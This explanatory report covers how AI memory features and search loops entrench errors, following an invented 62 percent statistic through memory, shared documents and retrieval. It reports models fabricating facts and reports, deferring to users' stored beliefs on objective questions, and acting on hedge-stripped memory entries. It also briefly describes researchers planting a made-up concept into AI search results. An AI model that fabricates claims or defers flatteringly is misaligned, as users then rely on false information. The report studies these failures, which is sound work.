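Memory entries can lose hedges such as "probably" or "I think", just as the owner's notes can. Each new summary is based on the previous one, so a lost hedge can't be restored unless the software goes back to the original conversation. If each rewrite kept a hedge 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of hedges would survive four rewrites.

Liu and Zhao found a naturally occurring example in their data. A fictional user named Sharon Brown "aspires" to establish a sports academy, but according to the saved entry she "is actively building" it. The entry also describes her friends, who are supportive in general, as supporting this project.

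They then followed entries through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. When Gemma wrote the entries, the share that changed whether something was presented as planned, uncertain or real rose from 15.8 percent at extraction to 78.1 percent by the fourth round. With Qwen, it rose from 12.0 to 92.6 percent. These figures fit the explanation above, but other things also changed between rounds, including the set of entries, so the rewriting may not account for the whole increase. Also, not every such change makes a claim more certain.

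Kwon (2026) studied lost hedges and their effects in *Manufactured Confidence*. In the experiment, an AI agent decides whether a fictional employee named Alice may access certain files. She has only basic viewing rights, but a user casually mentions that she was promoted to admin. The memory products Mem0 and LangMem both turned this remark into a confident statement that she was an admin, for all five phrasings Kwon tried. A simple store that kept the original words did not. Kwon also ran Mem0 with four different extraction models, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings.

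The entry's wording greatly affected the agent's decisions. When the entry plainly stated that Alice was an admin, all five models tested approved every request an admin could make. When it described her as "probably" an admin, the two Claude models approved nothing, while the other three still approved some requests. Four of the five models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement.

Kwon found that even a forged "system of record" label made no difference, and concludes that agents respond to the confidence of an entry and not to its source. This slightly overstates the result, because the plain statement had already led to the highest possible number of approvals and the label could not increase them. Kumar and Chopra, whose questions left more room for an effect, found that a "verified source" had a large one.

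Telling the extraction model to preserve the user's doubts cut wrongful approvals from 45 to 10 percent, but the agent still acted on statements that were originally made with confidence. Storing the user's exact words is less reliable, because the model reading them has to take the hedge into account. When the original remark was stored, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refrained from acting on it. The scenarios are few and artificial, so they show how a hedge can disappear but not how often this happens in everyday use.

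Repeated rewriting also appears to damage information other than hedges. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly used chains of translations, small changes in wording and fact added up as models reprocessed the same text. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a memory of lessons from 19 puzzles that it could already solve. The software revised these lessons after each puzzle, always with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6 percent of the same puzzles. When the software wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, the score stayed at 100 percent. These lessons were advice on solving puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show that a guessed statistic would come to be recorded as fact in the same way. But it does separate the effect of repeated rewriting from the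 quality of the original material, which Liu and Zhao's figures can't.

### False statements that survive updating

An update should remove a false entry once the correct information is available. Of the systems tested in HaluMem, only MemOS made more than half of the required changes correctly. The systems made wrong changes at most 1.15 percent of the time. When they failed, they usually made no change at all, in many cases because they had never saved the original fact. The low rate of wrong changes is therefore weak evidence that updating is safe.

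Updating is harder still when a user implies a change without stating it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning next week's commute should realize that this person can't cycle. The researchers built 400 such cases and hid them in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens.

When new information came in, LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems tested, found the matching old entry 60.5 percent of the time. But it classified only 3.3 percent of these old entries as needing a change. The outdated entries it left unchanged stayed in memory alongside the new ones.

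Explicit corrections seem to work better. When Alice's session also mentioned that she had lost her admin rights, both memory products Kwon tested recorded the change, and the agent did not wrongly approve any of 16 requests. When the change happened outside the session, the agent wrongly approved 69 percent of requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. Similarly, if the owner searched for the survey in a browser and found nothing, the memory system would have no record of that, and a later remark such as "let's leave the survey out" might not make clear that the figure was false.

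### How saved copies crowd out a correction

Some systems save the answers they produce from memory as new entries. One claim can then give rise to several entries that all appear relevant to the next question. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measure how much of the retrieved material comes from one original claim:

ED = Σ(w_r × b_r × s_r) ÷ Σw_r

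ED is echo density, and r is an entry's rank in the search results. The value of b_r is 1 if the entry descends from the original claim and 0 otherwise, while s_r measures how similar the entry and the claim are in meaning. The weight w_r = 1/log₂(r + 1) is larger for entries nearer the top.

Suppose a search returns five entries, with the 62 percent figure at the top. If the other four are unrelated, the echo density is 0.34. If the system has also saved two close paraphrases of the figure, and they rank second and third, the echo density rises to 0.72. A correction would then have to compete for the two remaining places, although nobody has found new evidence for the figure.

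For each of 190 questions, Li and colleagues planted a wrong answer in memory. They compared storing it once, retrieving it six times, and retrieving it six times while saving a new version each time. They then added the correct answer and ran 30 more searches without saving anything. Retrieval alone had almost no effect on echo density. Saving after each retrieval raised it sharply in all four memory systems, and it stayed high throughout the 30 searches. Old answers also reappeared despite the correction.

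The statement became harder to displace only because the system had processed it more often, which is a clear case of entrenchment. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred a claim that appeared twice to one from a better source, and this effect may make the entrenchment worse.

Li and colleagues' remedy groups entries by origin and passes only one from each group to the model. It also blocks old entries that a verified correction has replaced, and checks the final answer against the verified evidence. This raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2 to 91.6 percent with Kimi K2.6. However, the system always received a correct answer marked as verified in these tests. Without a verified figure to replace the owner's figure, grouping would still limit it to one place in the results, but the system would not block it.

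### How stored entries influence answers

A model can retrieve the right entry and still give a wrong answer. Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya report in *Conversational Hallucination Drift* that a model made up answers even when the correct one was in its context. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory associated Tuesdays with doubling a total. When asked for a plain total, the agent followed the memory and answered 122, even though it also identified 61 as the correct answer.

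A user's question can make errors more likely if it assumes that an old entry is still true. When Chao and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly whether a fact still held, it answered correctly in 92 percent of the simpler cases. When the question assumed the outdated fact was still true, accuracy fell to 30 percent. LightMem failed 99 percent of such questions even when it had retrieved the new information.

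Stored opinions can influence answers too. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models defer to a user's saved beliefs when a question calls for an objective answer. The researchers wrote 200 sets of memories with matching neutral questions, and placed the memories in the system message, much as commercial assistants do. Some memories recorded a belief about the topic, others a claim of expertise, and others something central to the user's identity.

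The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8 percent. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate at 59 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5 percent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on all of them. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the questions alone don't explain the high failure rates.

These rates are much higher than a user should expect in normal conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was unduly deferential. A model with an independent 70 percent chance of failing each time would have a 97.3 percent failure rate by this method. The test is good evidence that stored beliefs can sway nearly all of these models, but it doesn't measure how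 often that happens in normal conversation. All of the models now have successors.

Supplying fewer memories through a strict relevance filter cut the average failure rate from 88 to 14 percent, but it also raised the rate at which models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20 to 97 percent. Using a separate model to select the relevant memories barely reduced the deference, which makes sense because a user's opinion on a topic is relevant to questions about that topic. The 62 percent entry would easily pass such a filter because it is relevant to an introduction on data loss.

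### Keeping bad entries out

If false entries are hard to remove and easy to retrieve, it is best to stop them before they are stored. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems. Where a system had answered a question that the conversation gave no basis for answering, the paper traced 97.7 percent of the errors to the writing of the memory. Retrieval was the most common problem, at 63.8 percent, when the conversation did contain the answer.

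An unsupported memory entry can be an invention, which has no basis in the conversation, or an over-extended inference, which starts from something real but goes too far. For example, an entry might state that the user's company has no backups. This would be an over-extended inference if the user had once asked what backup software costs, and an invention if backups had never come up.

The MemGuard system is designed to prevent both problems by sorting information before saving it. It breaks a conversation into small units and labels each one as a lasting fact, an event or a rule for how to act. Each kind has its own store, and a new unit can only change entries of the same kind. In the paper's example, a user's friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. A system that stored everything together might turn this event into the general fact that ibuprofen works for headaches and lose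 the warning that it can trigger asthma symptoms. For each question, a model weights the stores by how useful it expects each to be, and the weights determine how many entries each store supplies. If the search returns 20 entries and the weights are 60, 30 and 10 percent, the stores supply 12, 6 and 2. The system also records links between entries so that it can retrieve related information from the other stores.

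On HaluMem's standard version, MemGuard scored 89.5 percent for the accuracy of saved entries, compared with 61.9 percent for the best earlier system. It also made 70.8 percent of updates correctly, compared with 62.1 percent for MemOS. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from the test setup, because MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the earlier systems had used GPT-4o for both. When Ha and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5 percent, a gain about half as large.

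MemGuard's storage was cleaner, but it answered 59.5 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for MemOS. It also took almost 18 seconds to save ten entries, while MemOS took about 0.2 seconds.

The system has a more basic gap in handling fabrications by the assistant. The survey sentence did appear in Monday's conversation, so an entry that repeats it is neither invented nor over-extended by these definitions. MemGuard's built-in check looks for information that the first pass missed, so it could even add the sentence if the first pass had left it out. Ha and colleagues' main results also omit HaluMem's distractor score, which would show how well the system handles such statements.

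### Fabrications in a working system

The experiments above use planted errors or invented users. *When Errors Become Narratives* records what went wrong in a real personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. The assistant collected notes, summarized them and sent the results to its owner. One job read about 290 notes each night and looked for connections between them. It once produced a false report in the following steps.

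1. A text from the web contained a malformed character, which cut off a request to a model partway through.
2. The software that handled requests rejected the incomplete one with an error message.
3. A logging function sent this message to the output channel that the job also used for its findings, so the job saved the error as a finding.
4. The store of findings filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
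5. A model received these lines with instructions to find connections between them, and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.)
6. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine update.

The most important repair was a single instruction that sent error messages to a different channel. The model could not detect that its input was faulty, and a crisis at a technology company was a plausible theme for a page of error codes.

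In another incident, the software saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model treated the alert as a task and gave made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third, a model read a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project, wrongly concluded that the project had been released, and announced the release. The papers were real, but nothing in the context explained why they were there.

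The study attributes all four of its fabrication incidents to polluted context, but one doesn't seem to fit. In that case, a model call failed, and an ordinary script then filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded it as a success. That leaves three cases in which a model turned misleading context into a false statement. The operator and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Even so, the study shows something the benchmarks miss: a person reading the output discovered about 70 percent of all the silent failures in the study, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests.

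### Facts about users and facts about the world

Most of these studies concern facts about users. HaluMem and STALE test only such facts, and MemGuard and Liu and Zhao also examine conversations that are mainly about people's lives. This focus is reasonable, since memory features exist largely to remember the user, but it makes false entries look easier to correct than many would be. Users know their friends' names and can recognize "Mark" as a mistake. The owner doesn't know small firms that well and would probably find nothing odd about the 62 percent.

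Kwon's experiment concerns an employee's access rights, which can be verified against a second record. The agent made no wrongful approvals when it could also consult a reliable staff directory. In PersistBench, the stored memories are the user's own beliefs, but the questions have objective answers, so a reply that defers to those beliefs may well be factually wrong.

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to the owner's case. Fifty of its 190 questions come from HotpotQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and the researchers ran further tests on medical questions. But they planted the wrong answers themselves. The false reports about Hugging Face and the software release came from models, in a system that somebody used every day, but they are only two incidents. None of these studies measured how often a false fact about the world reappears after an assistant invents it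 and it is saved in the ordinary way.

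## What the memory features of commercial assistants keep and show

To judge a figure that the memory feature added to Thursday's draft, the owner would need to know which conversation it came from and whether the owner or the assistant mentioned it first.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can reuse information from earlier sessions, and each gives users some way to review it. Microsoft Copilot also remembers past conversations, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini Can Now Reference Past Chats*, but that alone doesn't show whether users can trace or correct what it has saved.

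### What the assistants save

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory. The older kind is a list of saved memories, separate entries that the user asked ChatGPT to save or that ChatGPT selected as useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the newer kind, which OpenAI began to introduce in June 2026. A background process goes through many chats and keeps rewriting what ChatGPT remembers, without any request from the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may also use stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it searches them only when they seem likely to improve a reply.

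In OpenAI's example of the rewriting, the memory "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The new version will usually be right, but if the user canceled the trip and never mentioned it, the memory would be false and more definite than anything the user had said. Liu and Zhao saw plans turn into facts in much the same way in their experiments. OpenAI lists correctness among the problems it wanted to address, but the three abilities it reports testing (recalling context, following preferences and staying current) don't concern who first made a statement.

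Claude saves short entries, sorted by topic, during a conversation, either on its own or when the user asks, and the entries are available in the next conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists the user's role, projects, contacts and preferences among what Claude remembers. Users on paid plans can also ask Claude to search their old chats. The same entries are available in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, when it runs in the cloud. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a team explains its metrics once in chat and Cowork then uses them in every quarterly presentation it builds; a mistaken metric would spread just as easily.

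Gemini can refer to past chats without the user bringing them up, a feature that began to reach free users in February (9to5Google, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, 2026). Users can also enter details by hand, and some can connect Gmail, Google Photos and other Google services. A newer page called the Memory summary sorts what Gemini remembers into categories such as work and relationships. Keverenge reports that Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, 2026).

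All these features are mainly for facts about the user, so a statistic about small firms might never get its own entry. It could still appear within one, such as "The user is writing a proposal on data backup, which 62 percent of small firms lack". An assistant that consults old chats directly could find the statistic there without an entry.

### Tracing a statement to its conversation

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
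|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can view | Memory summary or list of saved memories | Every entry, by topic | Memory summary and a history of changes, where available |
| How the user can correct it | Edit it or tell ChatGPT | Edit it or tell Claude | Edit it |
| Path back to a conversation | Sources under some replies | Links when Claude refers to a past chat | The user can ask whether a reply used past chats |
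| Label showing who said it first | None described | None described | None described |

ChatGPT comes closest to showing who mentioned the survey, because its Sources panel can list a past chat for the owner to open and read. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped a reply, and that the memory summary may leave out details. Sources also don't appear in conversations shared by link, so a colleague who receives the owner's Thursday session can't see that the figure came from memory.

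Claude links to past chats in a similar way, but Anthropic doesn't describe such links for the topic entries. Users may therefore find an entry easy to read and edit without knowing where it came from.

Gemini users can ask whether a reply used past chats, but the model generates the answer, so it could be wrong. When a reply uses details that users saved themselves, a "Your saved info" label usually appears under it. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that this label is sometimes wrong too. The history of changes might show when an entry appeared, which would narrow down the chats to search.

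A conversation that contains the figure doesn't necessarily establish who introduced it. If the owner had pasted the notes into an earlier session, that chat would show the figure in the owner's message, and only Monday's chat would show the assistant introducing it.

The owner can also repeat the request without memory. ChatGPT has temporary chats that ignore memories, and Google lets users regenerate a personalized Gemini reply without personalization. If the new reply doesn't include the 62 percent figure, the figure probably came from memory. If it does, the model may have produced the same guess again, so this test can help find where a claim came from but can't confirm that it's true.

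### An audit of ChatGPT's saved memories

More precise tracing is technically possible. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their own data and donated them. The records linked each saved memory to the user message that had triggered it.

The researchers found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users. Only 84 entries, or 4 percent, followed a request to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT saved the rest without one. To find the requests, the researchers searched for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that". The search may have missed some requests, because the terms listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 users mainly wrote in other languages. Even if it found only one in five, nobody had asked for most of the entries.

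About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent described the user's psychology, most often a wish or preference. Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save and suggests less personal wording. The tool is meant to protect privacy and doesn't check whether the entries are true.

The researchers tested how faithful the entries were by having GPT-4o compare each one with the user's messages and earlier entries. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o called this weakly supported, because asking for similar bands doesn't necessarily mean the user likes Nirvana.

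Some low ratings have a harmless explanation. GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded. When one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, ChatGPT saved the user's name, presumably from the file, and GPT-4o rated the entry as unsupported by the message.

GPT-4o also lacked ChatGPT's replies, which is a more serious limitation for studying fabrications. If ChatGPT had invented a survey and saved it, the entry would have looked unsupported, just like the name from the hidden file. But if an earlier entry mentioned the survey, the new one could have looked well supported, because the comparison counted earlier entries as evidence. The 9 percent of entries with weak or no support is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of entries that were fabricated.

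One memory entry suggests that ChatGPT sometimes saves its own contributions. A user asked it to change someone's occupation from travel writer and photographer to "something more interesting", and ChatGPT saved that the person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The request didn't mention that job, so ChatGPT probably came up with it, although the user might have suggested it earlier. The person was apparently a fictional character, so the entry wasn't false, but a made-up statistic could enter memory in the same way.

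### Do old entries shape new ones?

Dash and colleagues also measured how much of each entry's wording appeared in the text available to support it:

overlap = words of the entry that appear in the comparison text ÷ all words in the entry

They repeated the comparison with progressively more text and had GPT-4o rate the support on a scale from 1 to 5 each time.

| Comparison text | Average overlap | Average rating |
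|---|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% | 3.40 |
| All the user's messages in the conversation so far | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier entries from that conversation | 70% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus entries from all past conversations | 84% | 4.25 |

Overlap rose from 63 percent with the conversation alone to 84 percent with the full history. The researchers take this as a sign that old entries may influence new ones. If so, one false entry could help create another, which would be a form of entrenchment.

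The rise could also come from standard phrases. The entry "User likes Nirvana" shares one of its three words with "Give me bands like Nirvana", an overlap of 33 percent. If the user's history also contains the entry "User likes jazz", the overlap rises to 100 percent because both entries contain "User likes", even though the Nirvana entry did not come from the jazz one. The ratings also suggest this, since adding all the old entries raised the overlap by 21 percentage points but the average rating by only 0.14. Comparing each entry with a different user's old entries would show how much of the rise comes from such phrases.

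The paper also describes the 84 percent as the share of entries grounded in the user's text, but by its own definition the figure is the average share of an entry's words that appear in that text. An entry can score high on this measure and still be inaccurate. For example, "The user has a backup policy" and "The user has no backup policy" share five of their six words but mean opposite things.

The audit covers ChatGPT's older saved memories in a small sample of users. The newer system combines information from many chats, so it may no longer be possible to link a remembered statement to a single message.

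### Moving memories to another assistant

Users can also take their memories with them when they switch assistants. The simplest method relies on copying and pasting, much like the owner's notes. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the process for moving to Claude:

1. The user copies a prompt from Anthropic and gives it to the old assistant.
2. The old assistant writes a list of everything it has stored or learned about the user.
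3. The user pastes the list into Claude.
4. Claude picks out the key information and saves it as new entries.

The prompt specifies the form "[date saved, if available] - memory content" for each item. It doesn't require the old assistant to record who first made a statement, how sure they were or which conversation it came from. Its instruction to keep the user's words "verbatim where possible" could preserve any hedges still in the old entries. Claude may drop the dates, since it extracts information from the list and doesn't necessarily copy it line by line.

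The list is model output, so it could contain mistakes that weren't in the old assistant's memory. The prompt includes an instruction to confirm that the list is complete, but the same model writes the confirmation. Users can edit the list before importing it and review the new entries afterwards, which mainly helps them catch mistakes about themselves.

When Anthropic replaced Claude's older memory system, it advised users who thought something was missing from Claude's memory to export their old memory, paste it back into Claude and highlight the missing part. This can restore useful information, but it can also restore errors that the change had removed.

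Gemini's import follows almost the same steps. In *Make the switch*, Google promises that Gemini will understand the "key facts you've shared with other apps", such as a sibling's name. That description leaves out anything the other assistant invented or wrongly inferred, which would be in the same pasted summary. Gemini puts the imported material in a new chat, so anyone tracing the 62 percent might get back to the import but no further.

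Gemini can also import whole conversations from a ZIP file, which should preserve much more about their origin. The ChatGPT records in the audit kept users' messages separate from the replies and included the time and the model used. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, an icon marks imported chats, and users can continue them in Gemini. If the import keeps messages and replies separate, the owner could open Monday's session and see that ChatGPT introduced the survey. Google doesn't explain whether Gemini distinguishes between the two when it uses the chat for a later reply.

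Importing a newer export overwrites the chats imported earlier. If the owner had continued Monday's chat in Gemini and corrected the figure there, the new import might erase the correction.

### What deletion does and does not undo

If the owner finds out that the survey doesn't exist and deletes the entry about it, the assistant can't use that entry again. But the figure could still be in Monday's chat, in Thursday's draft and in a notes file that the assistant can read, and it may resurface from any of those copies.

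To remove information from ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove it from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Deleting only the saved memory or only the chat can leave the other in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns memory back on. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces references to the information but doesn't delete its source.

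Deleting a Claude conversation used to remove its content from the memory summary. Anthropic states that in the new system, entries remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, so the user has to delete them separately. An owner who deleted only Monday's chat would keep the false entry and lose the best evidence of where it came from. It would be better to read the chat, then delete or correct the entry, and delete the chat last.

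Google tells users to delete every chat that contains the information and, if Gemini may also find it in a connected app, to disconnect that app. If they do only one, Gemini might still find the information in the old chats or the app. Deleting or changing an email may take days to affect Gemini's replies. Deleting a chat also deletes documents created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, so users may want to save any work they need first.

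None of these steps affects copies the user has already moved elsewhere. If the owner exported ChatGPT's memories to Claude in October and deleted the false entry from ChatGPT in November, Claude would still have its own version. The deletion also wouldn't change a proposal the owner had already sent to a client.

Deleting an entry also leaves no record that it was false. The model made up the figure, so it may produce it again when the owner next asks about data loss. Replacing the entry with a correction, such as "The survey behind the 62 percent figure does not exist", could make the model less likely to repeat it. But the model would have to receive the correction along with any remaining copies of the figure, and the companies don't promise in their help pages that a corrected entry will override an old chat.

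## Generated errors in shared documents and search results

Memory features mostly return a fabrication to the person whose session produced it, but shared documents and web pages can spread it to people who never saw that session, and to their assistants.

Suppose the owner of the IT company saves the finished proposal, including the 62 percent figure, in the company's shared folder. A colleague in sales asks an assistant for an email to a client about data loss, and the assistant takes the figure from the proposal in the folder. Another colleague asks for a page on backups for the company's wiki, and the assistant draws on both the proposal and the email. Three documents now contain the same figure, under three people's names. The two colleagues are less likely than the owner to discover the problem, because neither has the Monday session to reopen.

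If the company then puts the wiki page on its website, strangers' assistants can find it through web search.

### Counting one source three times

A colleague who finds the figure in three documents will probably trust it more than if it appeared in one. How much more trust Bayes' rule justifies depends on where the documents got the figure.

Suppose the colleague starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the figure is right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an independent document is three times as likely to give this figure if it is right as if it is wrong. Each independent document then triples the odds:

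new odds = old odds × 3^k

Here k is the number of independent sources, which may be smaller than the number of documents.

| Where the three documents got the figure | k | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from its own research | 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| All from one source of unknown quality | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| All from a source known to be a model's guess | 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If all three documents derive from one fabrication, the colleague should triple the odds only once, which gives a probability of 43 percent. A colleague who knows that a model made the figure up should not raise the odds at all, since a guess is no evidence about small firms. But one who mistakes the documents for independent research will triple the odds three times, become 87 percent sure, and see little reason to check.

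Readers can rarely determine k from the documents alone. An assistant rewrites the claim for each new purpose, so software that searches for identical passages won't find the copies, and readers can mistake them for independent sources. Models are prone to the same mistake, as the experiments with repeated tables showed.

### Do search systems favor generated text?

Copies of a generated error do more damage if search systems rank them above better sources. Many search systems use a neural retriever, a model that represents questions and documents as lists of numbers and returns the documents that best match the question. In 2023, Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers tend to rank generated passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, an effect they called source bias.

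Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result and then tested whether it depends on how developers train the retriever. They mixed human-written passages with versions rewritten by a model and compared how well each kind ranked:

relative difference = (H − G) ÷ ((H + G) ÷ 2) × 100%

H is the ranking score when only the human-written passages count as correct results, and G is the score when only the generated ones do. A negative result means that the retriever favors generated text. (The formula printed in the paper divides by H + G, but the published results match the version above.)

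The retriever Contriever initially scored 27.7 for human-written passages about scientific claims and 22.7 for generated ones, a relative difference of about 20 percent in favor of the human-written passages. After training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages marked as relevant, it scored 24.0 for human-written passages and 31.0 for generated ones, a difference of about 25 percent in favor of the generated passages. Retrievers without such training did not consistently score higher for either kind.

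In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections of documents and found the same pattern in the five trained mainly on relevance labels. Each of the five favored generated text in all 14 collections, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The other eight gave mixed results.

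Huang and colleagues suggest that passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use more specific words than the rest, and that generated passages differ from human-written ones in the same way. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut would therefore also favor generated text. But the evidence for fluency is weak. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in absolute value, and a related test by Xion and Nejdl did little better than chance. Training seems to cause the bias, but fluency probably explains only a small part of it.

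These studies limit the 2023 finding without overturning it. Source bias isn't built into neural retrieval, but MS MARCO is so widely used that many systems may have the bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports a different pattern in keyword search, which tends to rank generated documents higher when a model has rephrased the query. That could matter for assistants, which often write their own search queries.

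A preference for generated text doesn't necessarily spread errors. The generated passages in these tests were meant to say the same thing as the originals, so ranking them higher did little harm. But the wiki page could mislead the owner's colleagues if it outranks a government statistic that contradicts it.

### How models use the generated passages they find

After a search, a model must still choose which results to rely on. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gave models two passages for each question, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model, and used only questions for which exactly one passage led to the right answer. GPT-4 answered more than 91 percent of the questions correctly when the generated passage was the right one. When the Wikipedia passage was the right one, it answered only 17.7 percent correctly on one set of questions and 19.1 percent on another, although it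 had answered all of them correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

According to the paper, the preference arose mainly because the generated passages resembled the questions more closely and were complete texts, whereas the Wikipedia passages were excerpts. Neither reason concerns accuracy. The percentages aren't ordinary error rates, because such conflicts were uncommon. For GPT-4, the Wikipedia passage was right and the generated one wrong on only 763 of the 12,367 questions in one set.

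Newer models also seem to favor generated text, at least their own. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from real web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added these articles to the sources for the next round. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the sources. Druck and Smith report that the preference remained after they controlled for source quality.

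In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the answers eventually became almost identical. For example, when the question asked for the best products or performers, all ten answers in a round named the same ones. In one version of the experiment, this happened with 3 percent of such questions at the start and 22.8 percent after a single article replaced one of the web pages.

Druck and Smith excluded questions with one correct answer, so they measured a loss of variety, not a rise in errors. But when they ran one question nine times, different names remained each time, so chance in sampling partly determined which answer became standard. The 62 percent figure might become accepted in the same way.

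They also estimated that 42.7 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were at least partly AI-generated, up from 38.9 percent in January. Most of their questions compared products, businesses and the like, which attract a lot of marketing content, so the share may be lower for other subjects.

### How the loop preserves errors

In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) studied questions that do have correct answers. Five models answered the questions with the help of a search system, and the researchers added the answers to the collection that the system searched. After ten rounds, human-written text made up less than 10 percent of the top 50 results. The design probably contributed to this. The first round added five generated documents per question. If later rounds did the same, there would be 50 by the end, all written to answer that question.

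The errors became entrenched, although the share of correct answers hardly changed. The top five search results almost always included the right answer for questions that the models answered correctly, but it had almost always disappeared from the top five for questions that they answered incorrectly. Fewer than 1 percent of questions changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, between later rounds. Average accuracy concealed the entrenched errors because correct answers had become just as stable.

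Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten real web pages and gradually added 20 articles by GPT-5-nano. Once all 20 were added, the articles made up two-thirds of the documents but about 80 percent of the top ten results. Accuracy stayed between roughly 68 and 71 percent throughout. One likely reason is that GPT-5-nano based its articles on the real pages and often improved on them. About 67 percent of its articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52 percent of the real pages.

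Yu and colleagues also tested articles in which a model had deliberately replaced facts with plausible falsehoods. Keyword search ranked some of these in the top ten, and they made up 19 percent of those results by the end. A ranking model excluded nearly all of them, and the answering model rarely cited the ones that were retrieved.

That is encouraging, but the false articles started out as clickbait and didn't draw on the real pages, so the ranking model may have rejected them for reasons other than their errors. The owner's proposal is a sensible document with one invented number, so a ranking model would be less likely to reject it. False passages that do reach the answering model can severely reduce its performance. In one test in *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 82.2 with clean passages and 36.5 with polluted ones.

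Search tools can also pick up false claims from the live web quickly. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the researchers' attempts with other topics failed. The researchers planted the concept on purpose, but a fabrication published by mistake could spread the same way.

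Experienced researchers can also be misled. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes finishing an investigative story and suddenly fearing that it had missed something major, because of a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and unreliable answers from a search engine. One warning sign was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company also belonged to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office, a kind of clue that a made-up percentage doesn't offer.

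### Checking text before it is reused

Software could check each generated text before adding it to a shared collection. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) describes a system that saves an answer only if the retrieved documents support it, its sources are properly attributed, and it adds something new. The system saved 140 documents, while a system without checks saved 500.

This can stop a model from adding new fabrications, but it is less effective against old ones. If the assistant writes the wiki page from the owner's proposal, the 62 percent figure has a supporting document and a correct attribution. The page would probably pass, even though the figure was invented.

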